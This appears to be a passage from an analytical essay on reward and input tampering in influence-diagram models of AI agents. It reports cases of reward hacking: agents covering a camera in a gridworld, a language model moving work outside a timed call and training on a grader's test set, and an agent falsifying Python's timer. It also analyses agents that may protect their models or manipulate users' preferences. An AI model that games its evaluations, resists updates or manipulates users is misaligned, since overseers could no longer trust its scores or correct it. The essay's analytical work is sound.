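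The other drawing has two nodes, $O^{\mathrm{A}}_t$ for the agent and $O^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ for the reward function. If each has its own observation function, the agent can tamper with the reward function's observations without affecting its own. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{O,R}}_2 \to O^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2$ carries the same incentive as before, and because there is no information link from $O^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ to $A_2$, the agent has no reason to keep that observation accurate. Both versions conclude that separate observations strengthen the incentive to tamper. A fixed camera on the warehouse wall may be harder for a robot to reach than the camera on its own head, but the graph shows only that the robot could cover the wall camera without blocking its own view, not how difficult that would be.

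### A picture in front of the camera

The equation $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_t)$ leaves open which facts belong in the state and which in the observation function. An obvious choice is to put everything in the state, including the stones, the lighting and any object near the camera. Call this complete state $W_t$. The camera then always does the same thing, which is to record whatever is in front of it:

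$$O_t = C(W_t).$$

Suppose the robot holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. This changes $W_t$ but not $C$, since the camera correctly records the photograph. The action affects the reward only through the path $A_1 \to W_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, which is also the path for delivering a real diamond. A diagram at this level of detail has no separate node for the tampering.

The March 2021 version therefore defines the observation function by how the input relates to *task-relevant features* of the state, here the stones in the goal area. A footnote defines the relation, "somewhat loosely" by its own description, as the effect that an intervention on such a feature one step earlier would have on the input. For the photograph, this means asking what the camera would have shown if someone had put a diamond in the goal area or taken it out:

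| Goal area | Input with a clear view | Input with the photograph in front |
|---|---|---|
| contains a diamond | diamond | diamond |
| is empty | no diamond | diamond |

The input depends on the stones when the view is clear but not when the photograph is in place, so the photograph changes $\Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_t$. This holds even if a diamond is in the goal area and the input happens to be correct, because $\Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_t$ describes how the input would respond to a change in the stones, which a single reading cannot show.

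Farquhar and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld with this structure, called Camera Dropbox. The designer wants the agent to score with only one block. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera's view first and then score twice. They did not need to break the camera to do this. Blocking the view increases reward only at later steps, and agents trained with the alternative method, which leaves later rewards out of the objective for the current action, did not learn to block it.

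Which features are relevant depends on what the user wants done. If the robot's job were to hang photographs on the wall opposite the camera, the photograph would belong in $S_t$, and putting it in view would be the task. The August 2019 version adds a practical difficulty, which is that there need not be a clear boundary between the observation function and the rest of the state, either in the environment or in the agent's internal representation of it.

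### How much the view may change

The relation between stones and image also changes without tampering. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the relation changes whenever the agent turns its head. The March 2021 version therefore counts a change as tampering only if it takes the observation function outside its "intended range of variation". In the gridworld, any fake observation is outside that range.

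Because the range is "intended", the designer has to decide which changes the reward function should handle. The robot could not be allowed to look around if the range excluded every change, but with a wide range it might be allowed to stand where a pillar hides the rocks. What the range needs to cover also depends on how the designer draws the nodes. The August 2019 version puts the agent's position in $S_t$, so walking changes the state and not the observation function. The direction of the head could also go in $S_t$, and then the range would not need to allow for turning it.

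An agent can collect undeserved reward without faking any observations. In the 2021 gridworld, the reward depends on the *most recent* observation of the goal area. If the agent has seen its diamond there and someone then takes the diamond away, the reward stays at 1 until the agent looks again, so the agent has a reason to stay away from the goal area. Every observation was accurate when it was made, but the agent is gaming the reward function by exploiting the function's reliance on old information.

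Both versions of the paper class input tampering as a special case of reward gaming. The reward function is intact, but it doesn't check whether the diamonds are real, and the agent exploits this. Input tampering still counts as tampering with the reward process, because that process includes the camera. Much reward gaming involves no tampering. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, the inputs were accurate, but an agent earned more points by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race.

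If input tampering is treated as gaming the reward function, a better reward function might prevent it. A function that receives the whole history could detect a visit to the fake-diamond tile and withhold reward from then on. The March 2021 version proves this is possible with an extreme example, a function that gives reward only if the agent goes up, goes right (pushing the diamond into place) and then stops. Such a function exists for any task that some deterministic policy reliably performs, though Everitt and Hutter concede that it would usually be easier to program that policy directly. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ is still in the diagram, but the agent has no reason to use it, because it would lose all later reward by making a fake diamond.

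### Where the function begins

Between the stones and the reward there is usually a chain of steps. A camera $c$ produces an image, a recognition program $g$ counts the stones in it, and a formula $f$ turns the counts into a number:

$$R_t = f(g(c(S_t))).$$

The reward function can be defined to take either the image or the counts as its input, and the reward is the same either way. If it takes the image, an agent that rewrites $g$ has changed the reward function, so the path goes through $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$. If it takes the counts, the same agent has tampered with the input, so the path goes through $\Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2$.

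The choice of where the reward function begins affects which remedies apply. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function is protected against changes to $g$ only if $g$ is part of that function. If the function takes the counts as input, the agent will plan with the counts it expects the altered $g$ to produce. A designer who relies on current-RF optimization therefore has a reason to start the function as early in the chain as possible.

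Interfering with recognition does not always involve rewriting code. The August 2019 version mentions a way to put tape on a Stop sign so that a neural network classifies it as a speed limit of 45. A factory robot might put coloured tape around the building until its reward function registered all the boxes as in place. Everitt and Hutter list this as input tampering. One could also say that the camera recorded the tape correctly and the network was flawed, which would make this ordinary gaming.

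All of these labels can be applied to a recent case with a language model. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had found a new way to cheat in an evaluation of how much it could speed up the training of a language model. The evaluation timed one call. The model moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside that call, so the timed call only had to look up the result. Anthropic excluded trials with such problems from the final scores. These scores were used for evaluation, not training, so "reward function" here means the scoring procedure.

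| Where the scoring function begins | What the model changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| at the time reading, which a formula turns into a speedup | how the reading relates to the total work | input tampering |
| at the submitted program, which an unaltered script runs and times | only the submission | reward gaming |
| at the submitted program, but with the untimed function counted as part of the script | the script itself | reward function tampering |

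The first row uses the test from the photograph. Slowing the relevant computation would have raised the reading before the change, but not after it. The second row describes the same behaviour as exploiting a badly placed stopwatch. Choosing between the second and third rows requires knowing who owned the untimed function, and the graph doesn't include that information.

When an agent alters the clock itself, its behavior is easier to classify. The forum post *when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes agents that had to sort lists of up to 10,000 elements in Python within a time limit, with permission to edit the files that tested them. One agent replaced Python's timing function, `time.perf_counter`, with a version that reported falsely short times. This is input tampering if the reward function begins at the time reading, and reward function tampering if it includes the clock. Gaming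 is not a plausible label in either case, because the agent altered part of the measuring process. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned that its prompt encouraged creativity, so the case is stronger evidence that a model can do this than that it would do so without encouragement.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity by defining their categories by what an agent does to a workspace. Their benchmark for machine-learning tasks distinguishes evaluator tampering (modifying how the metric is computed or reported) from train/test leakage (accessing held-out data or labels during training). The software tracks edits and logs which files the agent opens. By these definitions, replacing the clock is evaluator tampering. In another evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting model on it, which is an example of leakage.

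The influence diagram groups these cases differently. In forecasting, the task-relevant feature is how well the model predicts unseen data. Training on the test set weakens the relation between that feature and the measured error, so one could call it input tampering even though the metric is unchanged. A log of opened files can reveal the leakage, but determining how it affected the score requires a judgement about the purpose of the test.

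### Reading the function and reading the camera

Since the two kinds of tampering have the same structure, the same remedy might seem to work for both. If scoring the future with $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1$ removes the path through later reward functions, scoring it through $\Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_1$ as well should remove the path through later observation functions:

$$R\big(O(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_1); \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1\big).$$

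An agent with this objective would evaluate each future state by what its current, uncovered camera would show, so fake diamonds would earn it nothing. The August 2019 version says this would work in principle but does not recommend it, because a designer can rarely supply the observation function.

To score a plan this way, the agent has to compute what the camera would show in states that have not occurred. This is harder than running the reward program on a hypothetical image, which only requires an image file. The agent would need either a real warehouse in the hypothetical state or a very good simulation of one, including the lighting, the camera lens and anything that might block the view. The March 2021 version also describes the observation function as more difficult to query, because its input is a state of the world.

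This is why the papers treat $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ as readable by the agent and $\Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_t$ as not, but the distinction comes from typical robots and need not hold elsewhere. In the gridworld, the designer could write down the observation function in a few lines. In the sorting experiment, the clock and the time limit were both software, and the agent could inspect the clock as easily as the tests. When a person judges the work, often after seeing only part of it, the reward function may be harder to read than the observation function. A robot could also learn its own model of the camera, but its reward would then depend on its beliefs about the world, which might change too.

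## The agent's memory and beliefs as nodes

If a reward function scores the camera image, a robot can raise its reward by putting a photograph in front of the camera, but the robot need not believe what the photograph shows. A reward function that scored the robot's beliefs about the goal area might therefore give no reward for the photograph. The agent's beliefs would then be part of the reward process, and the agent might have a reason to tamper with them. The two versions of Everitt and Hutter's paper represent beliefs differently in their diagrams and support different conclusions about whether it would.

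### Scoring the believed state

Bill Hibbard proposed this kind of reward in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to the delusion box. Hibbard's agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and computes its utility from the model. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner who cannot see or hear the dogs but is content, believing they are resting in the kitchen.

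Let $h$ be the agent's history, $q$ the model it has learned, and $z$ a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

If a robot is 90 per cent sure that a diamond is in the goal area, it receives 0.9 from a function that assigns 1 to a diamond there. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the utility depends on the entire history because the learned model does. A belief-based reward is therefore a special kind of history-based reward. The March 2021 version adds that a history-based reward can capture every task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of a belief-based reward is convenience, since the belief summarises a long history.

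Hibbard supported the proposal with two examples. In one, three switches run through a repeating pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a break at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. In the other, a single switch takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent earns 1 for each correct prediction. Both agents can overwrite their own observations, but neither gains by doing so. The agent with the single switch averages 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it keeps overwriting.

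These agents do not tamper with their observations because they need them to guess well. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has the same reason to keep the lens clear. But neither agent in the examples can affect the switches, so the examples do not test a task such as delivering diamonds, where an agent might gain more from believing it had succeeded than from succeeding. Hibbard also concedes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on further observations.

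Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general argument. They split the state into an inner state $\check{s}$, such as the position of the stones, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends on $\check{s}$ alone, the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\, u(\check{s}),$$

where $B(\check{s} \mid a)$ is the probability that the agent, when choosing, assigns to $\check{s}$ if it takes $a$. The condition of the sensors has dropped out of the formula, so covering the lens adds nothing. The result covers only a single action, and it assumes that the utility function can pick out the inner state from the agent's representation of the world. Scoring states is not enough by itself. A utility function that returned whatever number the sensor reported would also be a function of the state,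 and it would reward tampering with the sensor.

### A diagram that would contain itself

In the camera diagram, the reward has an arrow from the observation, which creates the path $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. For belief-based rewards, the August 2019 version attaches the reward to the state instead. No sensor gives a reward function the true state, so the diagram has to represent the agent's own view, in which $S_2$ is the state the agent expects when it plans. The observation then reaches a reward only through the agent's next action,

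$$O_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

and the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

This reading makes beliefs awkward to draw. If the whole diagram represents what the agent believes, a node for the agent's beliefs would have to contain the diagram, including that node, and so on without end. Everitt and Hutter knew of a formalism for such constructions but feared it would confuse more than clarify.

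That formalism is the network of influence diagrams, which Gal and Pfeffer (2008) described in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*. It lets diagrams refer to one another by name, so none has to contain another. The analyst draws several diagrams, called blocks, each representing one view of the situation. Within a block, a special chance node specifies which block an agent will use to make a particular decision.

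In one of their examples, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Advertising raises the chance of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but it also makes the executives overconfident, so they put the chance at 0.9. An arrow runs from the advertising decision to the node whose value sets which block is used for the production decision. If the company advertises, the overconfident block is used. A company that foresees this can take it into account when deciding whether to advertise. The early action changes the model behind the later one, which is the structure that Everitt and Hutter drew in 2021.

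Gal and Pfeffer forbid any chain of blocks in which one agent models itself at every link and the chain returns to its starting block. They prove that, with this restriction, an analyst can always convert the network into an ordinary influence diagram for several agents without creating a cycle, and could then look for directed paths as usual. The 2019 fear of confusion was still reasonable, because Gal and Pfeffer themselves call the converted diagram for a simple baseball example with only three blocks complicated and hard to understand.

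Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (multi-agent influence diagrams), go further by letting a model refer to itself. In their example, a human is testing whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly, but the system believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities. One model describes the real situation and another the system's view. Each model lists which models the human and the system believe in. The system's model lists itself for both, since the system is certain of it and certain that the human is too. Two models can thus express an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

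This is less useful for studying tampering. As Foxabbott and colleagues note, the overall structure has no graph, so one cannot apply the path test to it as a whole. Each agent's beliefs are also given at the start, and no action has an arrow into them.

### Memory as a single node

The August 2019 version adds a node $I_t$ for the information in the agent's memory at time $t$. Normally $I_t$ records the earlier states, actions and rewards, but the agent's first action may be able to alter $I_2$. The agent could then forget an inconvenient fact and expect more reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that makes its user believe the world is perfect.

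In the diagram, the altered memory has only one route to a reward:

$$A_1 \to I_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The route runs through the agent's next action, so the agent's only reason to influence its memory is to make it more informative. Everitt and Hutter conclude that none of the agents in the 2019 paper has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs. They also conclude that belief-based rewards remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function's input, since that input is now the agent's beliefs.

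They support this with an argument about timing. The agent chooses its action using its *current* beliefs about future states, and the action can't change those beliefs because it comes after the choice. Suppose the agent can either gather a diamond or alter its mind so that it will later believe there are four diamonds. Its current model predicts one diamond in the goal area if it gathers and none if it alters its mind, so it gathers. A footnote describes how an agent could be designed to choose differently, by having it predict its own future "mental states" and collect reward for those.

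Everitt and Hutter say that the memory node models many but not all types of belief tampering. An agent's beliefs depend both on its records and on the procedure that draws conclusions from them. The 2019 diagram has a node for the records but none for the procedure, because the diagram as a whole serves as the procedure. It therefore cannot represent the effect of an action that rewrites the procedure but leaves the records intact. For such an action, only the argument about timing supports the conclusion.

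The argument about timing also requires an agent that plans with a model. According to another footnote, the question may be subtler for model-free agents, which learn from the rewards they receive without predicting future states. Suppose such an agent's reward at step 2 depends on its belief at step 2. If one of its actions distorts that belief and a higher reward follows, training will reinforce the action, whatever the agent believed earlier.

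### Belief states and predictive models

The March 2021 version shows the procedure in a diagram. A predictive model, $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}$, forecasts the agent's future observations under each policy. It keeps a summary of the history, the belief state $B_t$, instead of reprocessing the entire history each time. The belief state contains everything from the past that the forecast uses, so two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same forecast for any policy. A belief state might be a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states, or the internal numbers that a neural network carries from one step to the next. The reward function scores the belief state directly.

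The model may change during the episode, so the symbols need two indices. The subscript gives the time step that a belief or reward concerns, and the superscript gives the step whose model and objective are in use:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2$ | the predictive model in use at step 2 |
| $B^1_3$ | the belief state that the step-1 model would produce at step 3 |
| $B^2_3$ | the belief state that the step-2 model would produce at step 3 |
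| $R^1_3$ | the reward for $B^1_3$, which counts towards the objective at step 1 |
| $A^2_2$ | the action at step 2, chosen for the step-2 objective |

$B^1_3$ and $B^2_3$ can differ even if the history is the same. In the paper's example, the agent is 90 per cent sure that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. One model codes this as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. Suppose that state 1 means the diamond is in the goal area and that the reward function returns the first number:

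| The agent's confidence that the diamond is in the goal area | Code and reward under $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_1$ | Code and reward under $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $(0.9, 0.1)$, reward 0.9 | $(0.1, 0.9)$, reward 0.1 |
| 10 per cent | $(0.1, 0.9)$, reward 0.1 | $(0.9, 0.1)$, reward 0.9 |

The agent does best to deliver the diamond under the first model and to push it out again under the second, although the reward function, the stones and the quality of the agent's knowledge are the same in both.

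An agent that foresees such a switch has a reason to prevent it. The diagram shows this as the path

$$A^1_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2 \to A^2_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3.$$

Like the 2019 path through memory, this path runs through the agent's next action. But that action may now serve a different objective, as it may when the reward function changes, so the path can matter for more than information. Everitt and Hutter conclude that, if the reward function is fixed, an agent that accounts for later changes in its objective may want to preserve its predictive model. If the agent could also change the reward function, it could let the model switch and make the function use the second number instead.

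This only partly contradicts the 2019 version. An agent that guards its model is still not trying to believe in more reward than it will get. But in the 2019 diagram, the agent's only reason to influence its beliefs was to be better informed, whereas the 2021 diagram shows that it might resist becoming better informed. The predictive model can change because the agent tampers with it or because somebody trains it further, so an agent that prevents the change in the table might be blocking an upgrade that would make its forecasts more accurate.

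Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent cannot use its existing model to identify a more accurate one in advance, because it would be judging the new model by the old model's predictions. The agent has to compare models against its record of past events. In Hibbard's framework, this learning happens automatically, without the agent choosing it. But in the 2021 diagram, the agent's action has an arrow into the next predictive model, so the agent may be able to interfere with the training.

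An agent that plans as though its current model will choose every later action has no such incentive. Its planning diagram has arrows into $A_2$ from $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_1$ and $B^1_2$. If the designer also makes the agent assume that later actions will not use $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2$ as evidence about the world, no path through $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2$ reaches a reward. This holds only if the reward function is fixed and the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The model would not be private if, for example, a supervisor read the robot's forecasts and rearranged the warehouse in response.

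### The path through the camera that remains

The 2021 agent collects reward for predicted belief states. Its pseudo-code picks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(B_i; \theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t) \,\Big|\, b_t, \theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_t, \pi\Big],$$

where $m$ is the last step of the episode, and $b_t$, $\theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_t$ and $\theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ are the belief state, predictive model and reward function at the time of planning. This closely resembles what the 2019 footnote warned against, since the agent predicts its own mental states and scores those. It differs in using the current model to compute them, so the agent cannot gain by switching to a more optimistic model. It can still change what the current model sees. The equations in the paper's appendix include every arrow of the path

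$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{O}}_2 \to O_2 \to B^1_2 \to R^1_2.$$

The graph therefore does not rule out tampering with the camera. The 2021 result about agents that ignore later changes rules out only an incentive to influence the predictive model.

If tampering with the camera does not pay, the reason lies in the probabilities. The belief state $B^1_2$ depends on the action as well as the observation, so a good model can take into account that the robot has just covered its own lens. Suppose the belief state is a list of probabilities that the agent updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Then for any action $a$ and state $s$,

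$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, P(s \mid o, a) = P(s \mid a).$$

The left side is the agent's expected belief in $s$ after it has looked, and the right side is how strongly it now expects $s$ to come about. Since the two are equal, covering the lens cannot raise the agent's expected belief in a diamond unless it also makes a diamond more likely. If the reward is proportional to the believed probability, rewarding predicted beliefs is equivalent to rewarding predicted states, and the 2019 argument still applies.

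An agent that updates less carefully can gain by deceiving itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes a chess program that is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. Both give 0 to a neutral position. One, with probability 2/3, gives −1 to losing, and the other, with probability 1/3, gives +1. The program learns which is correct from a reward signal that it can overwrite, but its learning rule always treats the signal as genuine. If it loses on purpose and sets the signal to 1, it becomes certain that losing is good and values the result at 1. By its original probabilities, the same plan is worth

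$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3},$$

which is worse than the neutral position.

Even an agent that updates its beliefs exactly may avoid evidence if its reward is not proportional to the probability that it has completed the task. The March 2021 version suggests that a reward function could give reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. Suppose the reward is 1 when the agent is at least 90 per cent sure that the diamond is in the goal area and 0 otherwise, and that one look would show whether the diamond is there. An agent that is 50 per cent sure expects 0.5 if it looks and 0 if it does not, so it looks. An agent that is 95 per cent sure expects 0.95 if it looks and 1 if it does not, so it avoids looking.

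### When the world model is wrong

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber described planners that exploit errors in learned world models, which might seem to refute the claim that agents do not tamper with their beliefs. The August 2019 version addresses this objection by treating the planner and the model together as one agent.

A constructed case shows how far this reply goes. The robot can deliver one real diamond, or it can wedge two rocks into a corner. Its model has a bug and predicts that the wedged rocks will put four diamonds in the goal area:

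| Plan | Diamonds the model predicts | Diamonds in reality |
|---|---|---|
| deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| wedge the rocks | 4 | 0 |

When the robot wedges the rocks, it acts on a false belief, which the 2019 claim does not exclude. It has not tampered with its beliefs, since the bug existed before it chose and was not its doing. The reply is therefore correct, but redrawing the agent's boundary is unnecessary here. Even if the planner alone counts as the agent, no arrow runs from the plan to the model as long as the model stays fixed. The planner is gaming the model, just as an agent can game an unaltered reward function.

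The boundary matters more if the model keeps learning from what the robot does. Training on a failed attempt in the corner would correct the bug. If the planner is scored by the rewards that later versions of the model predict, it has an incentive to keep the robot away from the corner in reality, because the model will keep predicting four diamonds for a plan the robot never tries. This incentive follows a path from the action to the training data, to $\Theta^{\mathrm{PM}}_2$, and then to the predicted reward. Scoring every plan with the current model removes the path.

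The reply also assumes that the planner and the model together gain nothing from errors. This holds if their reward comes from outside and reflects what happened to the stones, but it can fail with a belief-based reward, which comes from the system's own beliefs. After wedging the rocks, the robot may believe that four diamonds are in the goal area and collect reward for them. If it then looks and sees none, its belief changes and the reward stops, but if it never sees the goal area again, the whole system keeps collecting reward for an error.

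Everitt and Hutter expect that such errors will usually leave an agent ineffective. This is plausible for errors about how objects move, since a robot that makes them will fail at most things it tries. It is less plausible for errors about what the objects are. A model that misclassifies quartz as diamond may still predict the result of every push correctly, and the robot will then efficiently fill the goal area with quartz. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it also is to choose one that ranks highest only because of such an error.

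### What the reward function must be able to read

Belief-based rewards encourage the intended task only if the agent's belief states track progress on it. These states can contain only what the agent can infer from its past actions and observations, so some observations must reveal whether the diamond has arrived. If a model is trained only to predict observations, tracking the diamond improves its predictions only if some possible future observation depends on the diamond's location.

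The gridworld with fake diamonds meets this condition because the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake. The real diamond's position therefore affects what the agent might see later, even while four fakes cover its view, so an accurate model has to store that position. If the fakes were permanent, the agent would see the same four pictures for the rest of the episode, and its model could predict every observation perfectly without storing the real diamond's position.

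The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent may seek out belief states that the function misinterprets, which would be another form of gaming. Everitt and Hutter argue that correct interpretation is possible at least in principle, because the beliefs of an agent that does not tamper with its predictive model keep a stable relation to the world.

Hibbard faced this problem because a designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model. The designer supplies specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches them. It may find no match, or several. If the agent keeps learning, the match may change, so a function that assigns high utility when "John Smith is healthy" may come to depend on a different part of the model.

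## The human as fixed preferences, changing beliefs or a decision maker

Hibbard's designer has to write a utility function that can find "John Smith" in a model the agent has not yet learned. A designer can instead leave the reward function unwritten and build an agent that serves the user's preferences while learning what they are. How safe this is depends on whether the diagram represents those preferences as a fixed fact, a variable that the agent's actions affect, or the private knowledge of a second decision maker.

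### Rewards tied directly to the intended preferences

In the March 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter call this design direct learning. It drops the implemented reward functions and connects every reward to the intended one:

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*), \qquad D_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The agent observes the feedback $D_t$ but never observes $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ or the rewards. The feedback is only evidence about a reward function that already exists, whereas with a reward model it determined the reward. No arrow enters $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$, so $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ fails the path test and the agent cannot change its objective.

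The agent can still influence the feedback. Everitt and Hutter adapt their three earlier assumptions to find out why it would:

- Feedback is private, so there is no arrow $D_t \to S_{t'}$.
- Feedback is uninformative about state transitions, so there is no arrow $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_* \to S_t$.
- Rewards do not depend on feedback, so there is no arrow $D_t \to R_{t'}$.

If feedback is private and does not enter the rewards, every path from $D_2$ to a reward runs through the agent's next action:

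$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Both actions serve the same reward function, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. The remaining assumption implies that the feedback can be informative only about what the user wants.

The assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose the user answers aloud and a second robot obeys whatever it hears. An agent that already thinks the user wants diamonds may then ask a leading question to get the answer "diamond", because that answer sends the other robot to fetch some. The question affects the reward through the path $A_1 \to D_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, which does not pass through the agent's own next action.

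In the gridworld with a user tile, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to that tile as soon as possible and then collects what the user wants. Seeking information has its own risks, and Everitt and Hutter mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

### The likelihood the designer has to supply

To learn from feedback, the agent needs the likelihood $P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*, S_t, A_t)$, which gives the probability of each answer for each set of preferences the user might have. The agent cannot learn this likelihood from experience because it never observes the user's preferences, so it cannot check which answers go with which preferences. The designer therefore has to specify the likelihood, and errors in it can lead the agent to wrong conclusions about what the user wants.

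A variation on the expert-and-fool example shows the effect of a designer's wrong assumption about the user. The agent again has ten actions and starts with no answer, but there is only one person to ask. The designer assumes that the user's answers are right 90 per cent of the time, however the agent phrases the question. In fact, a leading question always gets the answer "rock".

If the agent also uses the designer's likelihood to predict answers, it expects both kinds of question to be equally useful. It has no reason to prefer the leading one, but if it happens to ask it, it becomes 90 per cent sure that the user wants rocks, on no evidence. Things are worse if the agent has learned from experience what leading questions produce but still updates its beliefs with the designer's formula. It then compares these plans:

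| Plan | Value the agent expects | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| take ten rocks | 5 | 5 |
| ask a leading question, then take nine rocks | 8.1 | 4.5 |

The agent asks the leading question. The argument that the graph rules this out holds only if the agent predicts and learns with the same probabilities.

One common choice of likelihood assumes that the user is approximately rational. If $Q(a; \theta)$ measures how well the user's action $a$ serves preferences $\theta$, then

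$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(a;\theta)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. Everitt and Hutter object that it does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted answer need not be anywhere near rational. An error in the other direction is also dangerous. If the likelihood treats a genuine correction as uninformative, the agent will ignore it.

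The March 2021 version describes another design that avoids this problem. The agent scores states with the implemented reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened, and the rewards depend on the reward function in the second copy. The agent's actions cannot affect that copy, so again the agent can only seek information. The agent doesn't need a likelihood for the user's answers, but it must predict how the user would have updated the reward function.

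### Letting the user's mind change

Everitt and Hutter restrict their analysis to a fixed intended task. People change their minds, though, and an agent that talks to them can be the cause. To represent this, replace the single node $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ with one node per time step and a distribution for how it develops:

$$P(\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,t+1} \mid \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,t}, S_t, A_t).$$

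The node now stands for everything that affects how the user would judge an outcome, including factual beliefs. A user who wants the shiny stones may stop wanting them after reading a report that they are glass.

Direct learning loses its main protection. If each reward depends on what the user wants at the time, the diagram contains

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,2} \to R_2.$$

The flip-and-fetch example can be changed so that the agent flips by persuading the user that rocks are worth having, instead of by stepping on a tile. The totals are still 7 for persuading the user and then fetching a diamond, and −3 for fetching twice. An agent built to care only about what the user really wants therefore has a reason to change what the user wants.

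The other designs fare differently:

| Design | Incentive if preferences are fixed | Incentive if preferences can change |
|---|---|---|
| standard agent | alter the implemented reward function | alter it, directly or by changing the user's mind |
| scores the future with its current reward function, anticipates later changes | preserve that function | preserve it, if necessary by keeping the user from changing their mind |
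| the same, but ignores later changes | none on the reward function | none on the reward function or the user's mind |
| direct learning | learn what the user wants | change what the user wants |
| reward function that would have resulted from a harmless policy | learn what that function is | the same |

The agent that anticipates later changes might hide the report about the glass stones, because a user who read it would change the reward function that guides the agent's next action. The verdict on the design in the last row stays the same, but the design becomes much harder to build. To predict the reward function it would have received, the agent must now model how the user's mind would have developed without its influence.

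This comparison only reads paths off redrawn diagrams. It is an informal argument, with no experiments behind it. It also still assumes that the user's preferences do not affect the state directly. When the preferences were fixed, an arrow from them to the state could only give the agent something to learn. When they can change, the same arrow gives the agent something to control:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*,2} \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

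A user who comes to like diamonds may start carrying them to the goal area. Even an agent that ignores changes to its reward function then has a reason to persuade the user to like diamonds, so the table's one unqualified result assumes that the user does nothing but give feedback.

A designer can remove some of these paths by changing which agent learns from the feedback. If people who have talked to one agent give feedback only for training another, the path through their beliefs no longer leads to the first agent's reward. This approach suits systems trained in separate rounds better than an assistant that has to learn during a conversation.

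### Which preferences should count

Once preferences can change, the intended reward no longer has a single value. In the persuasion example, the persuasive plan is worth −5 under the user's original preferences and 7 under the later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this ambiguity in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They extend the Markov decision process with a parameter $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions affect it.

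In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In another, a system can nudge Diana to exercise or leave her on the couch. The numbers are the same in both:

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before, or Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana when energized | −100 | 100 |

Suppose we score each step by the person's judgment at the time. Over $H$ steps, constant influence earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and inaction earns $10H$, so influence scores higher when $H \geq 3$. Many readers will find this result terrible for Bob and acceptable for Diana, but a formula that uses only these numbers cannot treat the two differently.

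Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, six of which appear below. The objectives differ mostly in whose judgement counts. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Bob initially has no interest in conspiracy theories.

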